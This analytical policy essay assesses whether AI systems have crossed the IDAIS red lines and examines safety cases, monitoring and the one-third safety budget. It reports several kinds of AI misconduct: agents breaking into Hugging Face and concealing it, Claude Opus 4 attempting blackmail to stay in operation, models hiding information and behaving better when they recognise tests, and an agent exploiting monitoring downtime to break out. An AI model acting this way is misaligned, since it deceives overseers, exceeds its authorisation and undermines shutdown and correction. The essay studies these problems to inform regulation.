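Whether a system can already improve itself without help depends on how large the improvement has to be. Training the 400-billion-parameter model from the discussion of registration took 16,000 chips 65 days, which would cost about $50 million if renting one chip costs $2 an hour. Training it on a billion more tokens took eight chips nine days, or about $3,500 at the same price. An agent with access to its own weights and a modest budget could plausibly do this further training and become better at one narrow skill, but it could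 hardly arrange to train a new model of that size without somebody noticing.

The wording on self-improvement supports two readings, so whether any system has crossed this part of the line can't be decided. Some systems probably have also crossed it if any measurable gain counts, but if an agent must produce a generally more capable successor, no public evidence shows one doing so without people. But the full line forbids systems that copy "or" improve themselves, so copying alone is enough to cross it.

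### Help with weapons

Hong and colleagues ran the most direct test of what AI does for beginners, in *Measuring mid-2025 LLM assistance on novice performance in biology*, published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. The participants then attempted laboratory tasks that together approximate the work of producing a virus from its genetic code.

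Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, but this difference could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This means AI may have reduced these beginners' chances by as much as a quarter or more than doubled them.

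The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is less useful for judging whether AI systems have crossed the Beijing red line, which concerns help to "design" weapons of mass destruction. The participants did not design anything, and a trained biologist who knows how to grow cells but not which changes to make to a virus might gain much more from the same model than they did.

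In the text that Tsinghua University published, the London signers wrote that frontier systems outperform PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to pathogen design, and that genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences instead of text, have already generated viable new organisms. In the best-known case, these were viruses that infect only bacteria. The statement includes no test results, so readers have to take the claim about outperforming experts partly on the signers' authority.

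Developers had meanwhile become less sure that their models were safe in this respect. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory had all been unable to rule out a danger in their tests, but none of them had shown that it existed.

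AI systems have thus approached the red line on weapons, and may have crossed it for people who already have training. Finding out would require a study comparing how experts perform on realistic weapons design work with and without AI. Such a study would itself be dangerous, and its organisers would have good reason not to publish the results.

### Cyberattacks

In July 2025, all 18 models in Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluation were below the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. The picture changed within a year.

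The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average.

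The test network was easier to attack than a well-protected company's. No defenders responded to the intrusion, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 provided some of the missing evidence. People had put the agents into an exercise that created the occasion for hacking, but nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target or directed the attack, so the agents acted "autonomously" in the most natural sense of the word.

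It is less certain that such an attack would meet the Beijing line's requirement of "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The line forbids the ability to cause such losses, so a system could cross it without causing any during a test. An intruder who controls a company's network can usually do expensive damage. In 2017, the NotPetya malware disabled much of the shipping company Maersk's network and cost it up to $300 million. A system that can take over a network without human direction could very likely cause a loss on that scale.

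The cyberattack line does not distinguish between one copy of an AI system and hundreds of agents running on a large company's computing power. A developer could object that the signers did not mean such a group by "an AI system," and this would matter if the question were what a lone criminal could do with one copy. But a rule that ignored groups of agents would miss how companies increasingly use them. The line is therefore very probably crossed, and the remaining doubt is about the size of the harm.

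### Power seeking

The Hugging Face break-in is also relevant to the line against actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence. The agents gained access to computers they had no permission to use, so they crossed the line if "unduly" means "beyond what the owner authorised". If it means "in ways that make a system harder to correct or stop", they came close to crossing it, because they tried to conceal what they had done.

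However, the Beijing signers wrote of actions taken "to" increase power, which suggests that the purpose matters. The agents may have broken in to get something that would help them in the exercise, and gained access only as a means to that. If the purpose has to be power itself, the break-in doesn't prove a violation.

In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 tried to gain influence over an engineer in order to stay in operation, so the purpose is clearer than at Hugging Face. Bengio had this kind of pressure in mind when he pointed out at the United Nations that an AI can get past technical security by persuading a person to act for it. But the engineer was fictional, so influence over the engineer would have given the model no actual power. A regulator could reasonably treat the test as a warning about how the model tends to behave rather than as a violation.

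No one can determine whether any system has crossed this line until governments define "unduly" and decide whether purpose matters. If they made unauthorised access the test, as Russell and colleagues do in one of their proposed red lines, the break-in would clearly violate it.

### Deception

*Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured how often models secretly withhold or distort information that matters for a task. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13 per cent of test runs and its smaller o4-mini in 8.7 per cent. After the researchers trained the models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting, the rates fell to 0.4 and 0.3 per cent.

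Part of this apparent thirtyfold improvement may occur only under observation, because the trained models also recognised tests more often, and models behave better when they recognise a test. The researchers found that this recognition explained some of the change, but could not say exactly how much.

Even the higher rates are far too low to count as "consistently", the word used in the Beijing red line, and much of what the models hid was unrelated to weapons, hacking or replication. At Hugging Face, the agents did try to hide a serious violation, but investigators discovered it.

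Investigators can count only the deceptions they discover, so they can't determine whether any system has crossed the red line on deception. A finding that a system hasn't crossed one of the other lines is also uncertain, because the system could be hiding a skill. That possibility doesn't cast doubt on confirmed cases of a system copying itself or carrying out a break-in.

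## Making developers prove that a system is safe

Tests can show that a system has a dangerous ability, but they can't reliably rule one out. The law therefore has to place the burden of proof on either the government or the developer. If the government bears it, a company may sell its model until officials show that it is dangerous, whereas a developer who bears it must show that the model is safe enough before selling it. Makers of new medicines already work under the stricter rule, and all five texts call for something like it for frontier models. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio and colleagues reason that tests easily miss problems and that governments may not gain the expertise to find them quickly, while developers know their own systems in depth.

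### Who has to be convinced, and of what

| Text | What developers must show | Who judges | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Their systems will not cross red lines | Regulators | Before release; for the most advanced models, also during training |
| Beijing | Their systems will not cross red lines | Not specified | Not specified |
| *Science* paper | Their plans keep risks within acceptable limits | Governments, with experts and outside auditors | Before high-risk steps |
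| Venice | The design is safe and will not cross red lines | National authorities, possibly with independent experts | Before release above set thresholds, possibly before further training |
| Shanghai (organisers' summary) | Results of safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) | Not specified | Before release, with monitoring before and after |

The Oxford signers wanted developers to demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction", in the wording published by IDAIS. This lets regulators decide but sets no standard, so a developer can't know in advance how much evidence is enough. American companies ran into the same problem in June 2026, after President Trump had signed an order on voluntary testing of frontier models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House staffer, describes the programme as compulsory pre-approval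 in practice. The government withdrew public access to Anthropic's model Fable and apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few American companies. According to the commentary, nobody in the administration knew what a company would have to show, so it would refuse every request. The refusals didn't last, since both companies were releasing newer models by September. But officials without a standard have good reason to refuse, because they would be blamed more for a disaster than credited for a useful product.

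In Beijing, the signers wanted developers to use evidence such as "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" (IDAIS' published text). These differ greatly in strength. An evaluation covers the cases testers tried. A quantitative guarantee puts a number on the risk, such as less than one failure in a million tasks. A proof covers every case, but only for properties that somebody has defined mathematically. Because the signers wrote "or", a developer could choose the weakest of these as long as it was convincing, and the signers didn't specify whom it had to convince.

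Under the *Science* paper's proposal, developers would try to show that a system's risk is below a limit, instead of promising that the system will never cross a line, which hardly any developer can honestly do. Governments would set the limit, have experts examine the developer's safety case, run their own tests and hold the developer liable if its claims later proved false. Liability matters because a company that has to persuade an official only once is tempted to exaggerate.

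The Venice standard is the most demanding. Its signers defined a high-confidence safety case as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe, according to IDAIS. Yet LeCun and Bengio have looked at much the same evidence for years and still disagree about the danger. In a contested case, a panel would in practice stand in for the scientific community, and whoever chose its members could decide the outcome.

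The organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement (IDAIS) mentions evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring, while Concordia AI summarises the demand as "safety assurance". Neither summary mentions safety cases. NetEase's *WAIC 2025* (2025), a post by a Chinese trade publication, adds third-party assessments, a way to switch a system off at any time and mandatory disclosure of risks. This post is a less reliable guide to the statement's wording than the organisers' summary.

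### From routine test to automatic shutdown

The Venice signers described the most detailed procedure. Suppose a company is training an agent to find and repair security flaws for banks. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps follow the Venice text.

1. **Routine tests.** The state requires regular tests for dangerous abilities. Every month, the company puts the unfinished model through a simulated attack of 40 steps.
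2. **Threshold.** Regulators have set the early-warning threshold at 20 steps. A model below it needs only limited testing. In May, the agent completes 24.
3. **Safety case.** The company now has to argue, with evidence, that its agent will not carry out an unauthorised attack.
4. **Independent review.** Outside auditors question staff, inspect systems and read internal records. The state may also require independent experts to approve the case before the company trains the model further or releases it.
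5. **Release.** Twelve banks may use the agent, each on a network listed in the safety case.
6. **Monitoring.** Software assesses the agent's behaviour continuously, and the company reports incidents to a central database. It also tells the authorities which critical systems depend on the agent.
7. **Automatic shutdown.** One bank connects the agent to a payment company's network, which is not on the list. The software detects an unapproved setting and safely suspends the agent.

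An early-warning threshold has to leave room for progress between tests and for abilities that the tests miss. If the agent can gain 8 steps in a month and better tools can add another 10 after release, a model that completes 22 steps today might soon complete all 40. A threshold of 20 is then about right, and one of 30 would give warning too late. Bengio and colleagues likewise ask for large safety margins, which could shrink as tests improve. Such margins matter because abilities can grow quickly, as in hacking, where models went from below Shanghai AI Laboratory's threshold to a complete simulated attack in nine months.

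Because the agent showed the necessary skills in tests, the company's safety case has to rely on barriers. The agent can reach only listed addresses and can't alter its own logs, another program checks each command, and a bank employee must approve any command that could interrupt payments. Under the *Science* paper's definition, each claim has to be falsifiable. The company could write "Testers tried 3,000 times to make the agent contact an unlisted address, and never succeeded," since another team can repeat the attempt, but not "The agent is well contained." The company also has to describe what could still go wrong, such as an employee adding the wrong address or a thief stealing the model's weights. This argument treats the barriers as part of the system, which a strict reading of the Beijing line on cyberattacks would not allow.

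The Venice signers wanted the safety cases of sufficiently advanced systems to cover the company as well as the model. An auditor might ask whether the head of safety can stop a release and whether managers lose a bonus if a release is late. The signers also suggested giving AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public, similar to the one doctors and lawyers have. An engineer who knew that the company had left a failed test out of its safety case would have to object.

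These questions about the organisation matter because people who already believe a system is safe can overlook its dangers. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was already safe and treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. An AI company that has announced a launch date is under similar pressure to treat its safety case as paperwork, even though its system has no comparable record.

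Monitoring is also difficult because false alarms can far outnumber real violations. Suppose the twelve banks give the agent 100,000 tasks a day and the monitoring software wrongly flags one in 1,000. Staff would then receive 100 false alarms a day. If a real violation happens once a month, they have to examine about 3,000 false alarms to find it, and they may stop looking carefully long before then. Another reason the Venice signers had for monitoring is that agents will deal with other agents and with users in ways no test before release can fully reproduce.

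Automatic shutdown can fail too. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), an automated kill switch failed on 20 September 2026, and the model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A safety case that relies on a kill switch should therefore include evidence that the switch works, from regular drills on the machines that run the model, and explain what happens if it fails.

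### Three million clean trials

A quantitative safety case needs an estimate of how often the system fails. The 3/n limit from the discussion of propensity tests comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

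(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails in fewer than one task in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

A large company could run three million trials. If each takes an hour and costs $2, 10,000 copies of the agent working in parallel would finish in twelve and a half days, for a total of $6 million. Checking the results is harder. If the checking program misses half of all failures, the developer needs twice as many trials to establish the same bound on the failure rate.

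Whether a failure rate of one in a million is good enough depends on the harm a failure could cause. At that rate, a service that handles a million tasks a day could fail once a day. This may be acceptable if a failure means a wrong invoice, but not if it could mean a catastrophe. To show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below 1 per cent a year, the developer would need about 110 billion trials without a failure, equal to 300 years of the service's traffic.

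Aircraft makers face the same problem. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system less than once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can fly that many hours before selling a plane. Manufacturers combine evidence about separate parts instead. An AI developer could try this as well. If 3,000 clean trials show that an agent attempts to break out in fewer than one task in 1,000, and 3,000 staged attempts show that the barriers fail less than once in 1,000, the combined rate is below one in a million:

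1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

This takes 6,000 trials instead of three million, although the confidence is somewhat lower because both estimates have to be right. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Unlike a valve, a capable agent might attempt to break out only when it has noticed that the monitoring is down. If half of its attempts succeed for this reason, the combined rate is one in 2,000, which is 500 times worse than the rate claimed in the safety case.

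### Tests that differ from real use

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble the work the system will do after release. Suppose one real task in 10,000 involves contradictory orders from two managers, the agent does something dangerous in a tenth of these cases, and no test includes such orders. The agent can pass three million trials and still fail in one real task in 100,000, which is ten times the rate the developer claimed to have ruled out. Running more trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

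Developers can reduce this risk by building tests from records of real tasks and by releasing the system to a few customers first. But users keep finding new purposes for a model, and attackers look for situations that the testers missed. Testers also learn less from a million small variations on one test than from a million different tests, since an agent that passes one variation will probably pass the others.

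The calculation fares even worse if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which it does with probability d. Only the unrecognised trials then provide any information, and the upper bound becomes

3 / (n × (1 − d))

If the model recognises 99.9 per cent of the tests, three million clean trials count as only 3,000, and the true failure rate could be one in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about its behaviour in use. Testers usually don't know what share of the tests the model recognises, so they can't correct for it with confidence. Bengio and colleagues raised this problem when they warned that AI systems, like people, might behave differently under evaluation. It is also a reason to give auditors access to a model's inner workings, which may reveal that it has recognised a test.

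Failures during tests are easier to interpret, since the model has no obvious reason to fake them. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents in controlled cyber evaluations, with no known harm. These failures refute any claim that such agents always stay within their limits. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of trials.

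### Building safety in from the start

In Shanghai, the signers asked for research on AI that is safe by design, which would rely less on testing after a system is built. The ITU report on AI governance connects this idea with Ya-Qin Zhang and describes it as building in safeguards from the start instead of patching a system after release. According to Concordia AI, Dawn Song, who signed in Oxford and Beijing, argued in 2024 that existing safety methods are fragile under deliberate attack and called for designs with provable guarantees.

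Such a guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the whole model. Suppose an agent writes a program for a hospital and has to supply a mathematical proof that the program changes only the appointments database. A small, simple checker verifies the proof and blocks the program if the proof contains a mistake. The hospital has to trust the checker, but not the agent. Shanghai AI Laboratory has begun a similar project, SafeWork-V1, which verifies code written by AI agents.

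The proof covers only what is in the specification. A program that provably changes nothing except the appointments database can still cancel every appointment in it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and colleagues propose a more general design with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's outputs affect the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the outputs against both. For code, the mathematical model can be quite exact because computers follow known rules. No comparable model exists for an email that might persuade an employee to disclose a password. Safe-by-design methods are therefore likely to help first with software and machinery, and much later with persuasion or biology.

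### Can anyone write such a safety case?

A critic can object that the Venice standard is impossible to meet. If no test can rule out a hidden ability and nobody can describe the world mathematically, then nobody can write a high-confidence safety case for an advanced general-purpose system, and a rule that requires one would in effect ban such systems.

The signers concede in the Venice preamble that the science needed to control advanced AI systems does not exist yet, and Bengio and colleagues call rigorous risk assessment for frontier models an open challenge. They argue that safety cases are still easy to write while a system's abilities are limited, because the developer can show that it can't do serious harm. This argument was good in 2024 but is now weaker for cyberattacks, because the best models can take over a simulated company network.

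One could reply that developers who can't prove a system is safe should wait. A drug company can't sell a medicine without showing that it is safe, however hard the trial would be. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, makes this comparison to argue that companies shouldn't evaluate their own risks. The comparison supports the principle better than the feasibility of the tests, because medical researchers can compare patients who take a drug with patients who don't, and a pill doesn't act differently because it is in a trial. Waiting also has drawbacks, since a blocked model can't help banks find their security flaws, and a competitor abroad may not wait.

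Another reply is that governments and companies should fund the missing science, as the signers demand. This is reasonable, but Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that such research could easily take decades to mature, so it won't settle whether a company may release a model in the near future.

Karnofsky, who takes a position between regulating now and waiting, wants companies to develop safety practices as they develop products, by publishing a rough first version, trying it, noticing what goes wrong and improving it. He thinks critics should worry less about a lack of rigour in early versions and more about how often companies revise them and whether they resolve open questions. This method works well for mistakes that a company survives and learns from, but poorly for an irreversible loss of control, which is the case the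 signers care about most. Companies can also weaken their promises when they revise them.

The objection is strongest against a safety case for a general agent that anyone may use for anything. It is much weaker against the bank example, where the developer makes a narrow claim about one setting and outsiders can test the barriers. Regulators could accept safety cases of this kind now and refuse wider release until better methods exist. They would have to be stricter with open-weight models, because a developer who publishes the weights gives up the barriers, the monitoring and the ability to shut the model down.

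### Company promises, audits and laws in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the voluntary commitments that the Venice signers wanted to build on. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A revision that took effect in February 2026 introduced regular risk reports but dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In a risk report, as in a safety case, the developer sets out its own argument. Under the Venice scheme, however, a developer whose argument failed would have to stop regardless of what its competitors did.

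OpenAI published a text on safety cases for training in September 2026. The Oxford signers had wanted proof at that stage for the most advanced models, since an agent with access to tools can do damage before its release. At the end of that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, Fladgate reports. Companies evidently do sometimes decide against releasing their own products, but a company that judges its own safety can also change the standard, as Anthropic did.

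On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, sets no technical standards and names no auditors.

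Even if every company complied, the accord would not shift the burden of proof as the signers wanted. Its auditors assess whether a company's controls operate as intended, whereas a reviewer of a safety case has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company whose policy is to inspect 1 per cent of its agents' work would pass the audit if it did so, even though 1 per cent may be far too little. The board committee has the authority to act on a bad report, but its members answer to shareholders, who would lose money from a delay.

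American states are adding legal duties. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*, while Connecticut requires only internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers. Bills in Congress would require evaluations before release, independent audits and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November. Annual audits suit frontier models poorly because a company can train, release and replace a model between two audits. The auditor may then find a fault only after millions of people have used the model. The Venice signers asked for audits before deployment, which would come early enough to prevent this.

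Australia has moved closer to the scientists' position. On 10 November 2026, its government said it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, manage serious risks and publish safety frameworks, with a regulator to enforce these duties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law yet, and that the government has not said which models the law would cover.

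All of these schemes need competent and independent auditors. Hatheway doubts that there are enough, because nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go to the private sector and outside auditors depend on data and computing power that companies control. The *Science* paper and the Venice statement both include a right of access, which would help with the data but not with the shortage of people. Elon Musk has proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. They have the expertise, but each would have a commercial interest in delaying its rivals or in secretly agreeing with them to pass one another's models.

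Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* summarises a plan by the organisation Fathom for governments to authorise independent verification organisations. If a developer passed their assessment, courts would presume that it had met a heightened standard of care unless somebody showed otherwise. This legal advantage gives companies a reason to seek an audit, but also a reason to choose the most lenient auditor, as borrowers did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee on all developers.

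## The call to spend one third of AI research budgets on safety

The Oxford and Beijing statements and the *Science* paper call on companies and governments to spend at least one third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety. Developers can't write a convincing safety case for the most capable systems until researchers find better methods, and that research costs money.

### Who should pay, and for what

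| Text | Who should pay | Purpose | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Leading AI developers; government agencies | AI safety; from governments, safety and governance research at universities and non-profits | At least one third |
| Beijing | AI developers; government funders | Safety | At least one third |
| *Science* paper | Major technology companies; public funders | Safety and ethical use | At least one third |
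| Venice | States, philanthropists, companies and experts, through global funds | Independent research on safety and verification | "A significant fraction" of global AI R&D spending |
| Shanghai (summaries) | Not specified | Research on systems that are safe by design | No figure |

The Beijing wording, as published by IDAIS, covers AI developers in general. A start-up with twelve engineers that only makes invoice-sorting software would have to put four of them on safety. The Oxford statement and "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science*, avoid this by addressing only leading or major companies.

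Bengio and colleagues include "ethical use", so a company could count a study of whether its hiring software discriminates against women toward the one third, but it probably couldn't under the Beijing wording. The Oxford text also differs between its two languages. In the English version, developers should spend the money "on AI safety", while the Chinese version that CHAI published alongside it has "AI safety research". The Chinese version therefore more clearly excludes the cost of paying 500 people to review suspicious chats, which is safety work but not research.

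The Oxford signers wanted governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion" (IDAIS). They did not specify whether this meant a third of the whole AI research budget or a third of the part that goes to universities and non-profits. If a government spends $3 billion a year on AI research, $1 billion of it at these institutions, the first reading would require $1 billion, all the money they receive for AI. The second reading, which is probably what the signers meant, would require $333 million.

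In Venice, the signers wanted to put the money into global funds, partly to develop methods for checking claims about AI systems. One of their two lists of contributors names governments and philanthropists, to keep the research independent, and the other adds corporations (IDAIS). They didn't explain why they replaced one third with "a significant fraction", which could mean 2 per cent or 30, though a third of the world's AI research spending would have been an implausible sum to collect in international funds.

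Neither the organisers' summary for Shanghai nor Concordia AI's includes a figure. In the text that Tsinghua University published from London in 2026, the signers asked governments to fund "sustained safety research", again without giving a figure.

### Why one third?

The signers never explained how they arrived at one third. The closest they came was writing in the *Science* paper that the safety budget should be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If the rest of the budget goes to capabilities, safety gets half as much as capabilities. The two would be equal only if another third went to work that is neither, such as user interface design.

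Their other reasons support spending more, but not any particular share. The Oxford signers wrote that safe advanced AI would require "immense research progress", and the Beijing signers wrote that the field needed additional funding to grow. Bengio argued that investment had to come fast because AI was progressing much faster than the precautions, according to Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*. These arguments would fit a quarter or 40 per cent equally well. To defend one third, the signers would have to know how much each extra dollar reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. The figure works better as a demand to make safety a main part of AI research than as an estimate of what safety will cost.

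### What it would cost one company

Suppose a company spends $9 billion a year on AI research and 5 per cent of it, $0.45 billion, on safety. One third of the budget is $3 billion. If the total stays the same, the company has to move

3 − 0.45 = 2.55 billion dollars

to safety, which cuts all its other research by 30 per cent. If it protects its other research and adds new money instead, the total grows as well, so it needs more. With x as the new money in billions,

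(0.45 + x) / (9 + x) = 1/3, so x = 3.825

The company would have to raise its research budget by about $3.8 billion, or 42.5 per cent. In general, a company with a research budget R that now spends a share s of it on safety needs R × (1 − 3s) / 2 in new money to reach one third.

A growing company can reach the target without cutting other research. If its budget doubles to $18 billion, it can spend $6 billion on safety and still increase spending on other research from $8.55 billion to $12 billion. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) reports that revenue from frontier models grew by over 400 per cent in a year. Revenue is not profit, but growth on that scale makes it harder to argue that companies must abandon other work to meet the target.

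A company that diverts $2.55 billion to safety on its own may fall behind a rival that doesn't. This is a good reason for a common minimum, set by law or by agreement between companies, but the signers asked companies for a commitment rather than asking governments for a law.

### How much goes to safety now

The *Science* paper's estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety relies on two counts from Georgetown University. One of them, Toner and Acharya's *Exploring clusters of research in three areas of AI safety* (2022), covers robustness (whether a system still works in unusual conditions), interpretability (how a model works inside) and reward learning (how a system learns what people want). These topics include much ordinary engineering. For example, a paper on how a camera recognises road signs in fog counts as robustness research, although it does little to prevent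 a loss of control over AI.

Staff numbers at OpenAI show a similar pattern. Its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems more intelligent than people, had about 25 members, or about 3 per cent of the roughly 770 people the company employed in late 2023. The team figure excludes colleagues who tested current models, and the company total includes lawyers and salespeople.

The only available figure for computing power is second-hand. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary on the programming news site daily.dev, cites a New Yorker investigation as finding that the same team received 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute. This figure, too, covers only one team rather than all of the company's safety work.

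The signers set their target in money, which is the hardest of these measures for outsiders to find. Alphabet, for example, publishes a single total for research and development. Staff numbers are a poor substitute because computing is so expensive. If the company in the example spends $7 billion on computing and $2 billion on people, and its safety teams have a third of the people but 5 per cent of the computing, safety receives

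(2 / 3) + (0.05 × 7) ≈ 1.02 billion dollars

or 11 per cent of the budget. The company could truthfully announce that every third researcher works on safety and still be far from the target.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI had made a similar promise in July 2023, three months before the Oxford meeting. When it set up the Superalignment team, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team in May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that the team never received anything close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work.

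The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As the company added chips, the team's share could shrink without OpenAI breaking its promise. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips then and doubled its stock every year, the promised 20,000 would be 20 per cent of the total in 2023 but only 2.5 per cent of the 800,000 it would have in 2026.

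OpenAI also never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent, one of Kahn's sources said. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. In the last case, nobody could have accused the company of breaking its promise until 2027.

In practice the team got its compute from a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Five of the sources thought the problem worsened after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted as a board member to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman. Altman returned within days and Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had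 existed from the start.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But after resigning, Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the claim of a shortage, though not the exact share. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones.

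Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by August, including co-founder John Schulman. Leike and Schulman both stayed in the field, moving to Anthropic.

The one-third demand avoids one weakness of OpenAI's pledge because it applies to the whole research budget, so it grows with that budget. But it shares the pledge's other weaknesses, since the signers set no deadline, named nobody to check the figures, and defined safety loosely.

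### Work that could count either way

The company in the example spends $800 million a year on training its models to do what users ask. The Oxford signers wanted systems "demonstrably aligned with their designer's intent", which seems to include this work. But the company would do most of it anyway, because a chatbot that ignores requests wouldn't sell. The company could count only work on the problems that Bengio and colleagues expect to remain as systems improve. That would include research on how to notice a false but convincing answer, but not training a model to format a table correctly.

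**Security.** The company spends another $700 million on protecting its model weights from theft. Chinese translations of both versions of the demand use the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, so a Chinese reader could easily include this spending. In English, the Oxford signers listed "information security and model safety" as separate subjects for auditors, which suggests that they saw a difference. It seems fair to count a project to design a chip that makes weights harder to steal, because it is research and reduces a danger the signers worried about. It also seems fair to leave out guards and firewalls, which are not research.

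Suppose a company has a $300 million interpretability team that studies how its models work inside. The team finds a circuit that makes a model bad at arithmetic, and engineers repair it. Bengio and colleagues name interpretability as a safety problem, so the study counts as safety research under their wording, but the repair is product development. The company could split the cost between the two according to the purpose it recorded before the project began. It could also consider whether it publishes the method, since the Oxford signers wanted companies to share safety advances widely. However, publication can't be a strict condition, because some findings would also help attackers.

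The problem is greatest for products that don't work unless they are safe. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, could probably count far more than a third of its research as safety research without changing any of it.

### Relabelling, a shortage of people and wasted money

If the company in the example counts all three activities, its safety spending rises from $0.45 billion to $2.25 billion, or 25 per cent of its budget, even though nobody's work changes. A critic can fairly say that companies would meet the target by relabelling existing work. The signers could reply that a published list of projects would let outsiders recalculate the share, and that a company should have to apply the same definition to last year's budget, which would remove the apparent jump from 5 to 25 per cent. The Venice funds offer a stronger safeguard, since their managers, rather than the companies,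 would decide which projects count.

Even honest companies might struggle to find enough safety researchers. At $1 million per researcher, $2.55 billion would pay for 2,550, about a hundred times the size of the Superalignment team. Hiring that quickly would probably bring in many people who know little about the subject. The Beijing signers saw part of this problem and proposed visiting-researcher programmes, workshops and conferences to help the field grow. A company could also raise safety's share of its research budget by five percentage points a year and reach one third in about six years. Much of the money would go on computing anyway. The Superalignment team had ideas it couldn't test because it lacked chips, so at least some safety researchers could have used a larger budget immediately.

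The more serious objection is that spending doesn't guarantee results. A company could spend $3 billion on tests that all miss the same danger. Like average speed in the traffic simulation, the share spent on safety can rise without achieving what people want. The signers' best reply is that they also asked for safety cases, which are used to judge the system rather than the budget. A spending target is easier to set until developers can write safety cases for general-purpose systems.

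In the published version of their paper, Bengio and colleagues also suggested ways to pay for results, including prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy something that doesn't exist yet. For example, a government could promise $200 million for a method that finds deliberately hidden skills in 99 of 100 test models. It would pay nothing if everyone failed. This suits problems with a clear test, but a funder can't write such a contract for basic research whose results nobody can describe in advance.

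### Has anyone reached one third?

By late 2026, no company or government was publicly known to have reached the target. It is hard to rule out that a company such as Anthropic had done so, because it does a lot of safety research but doesn't publish a budget broken down by purpose.

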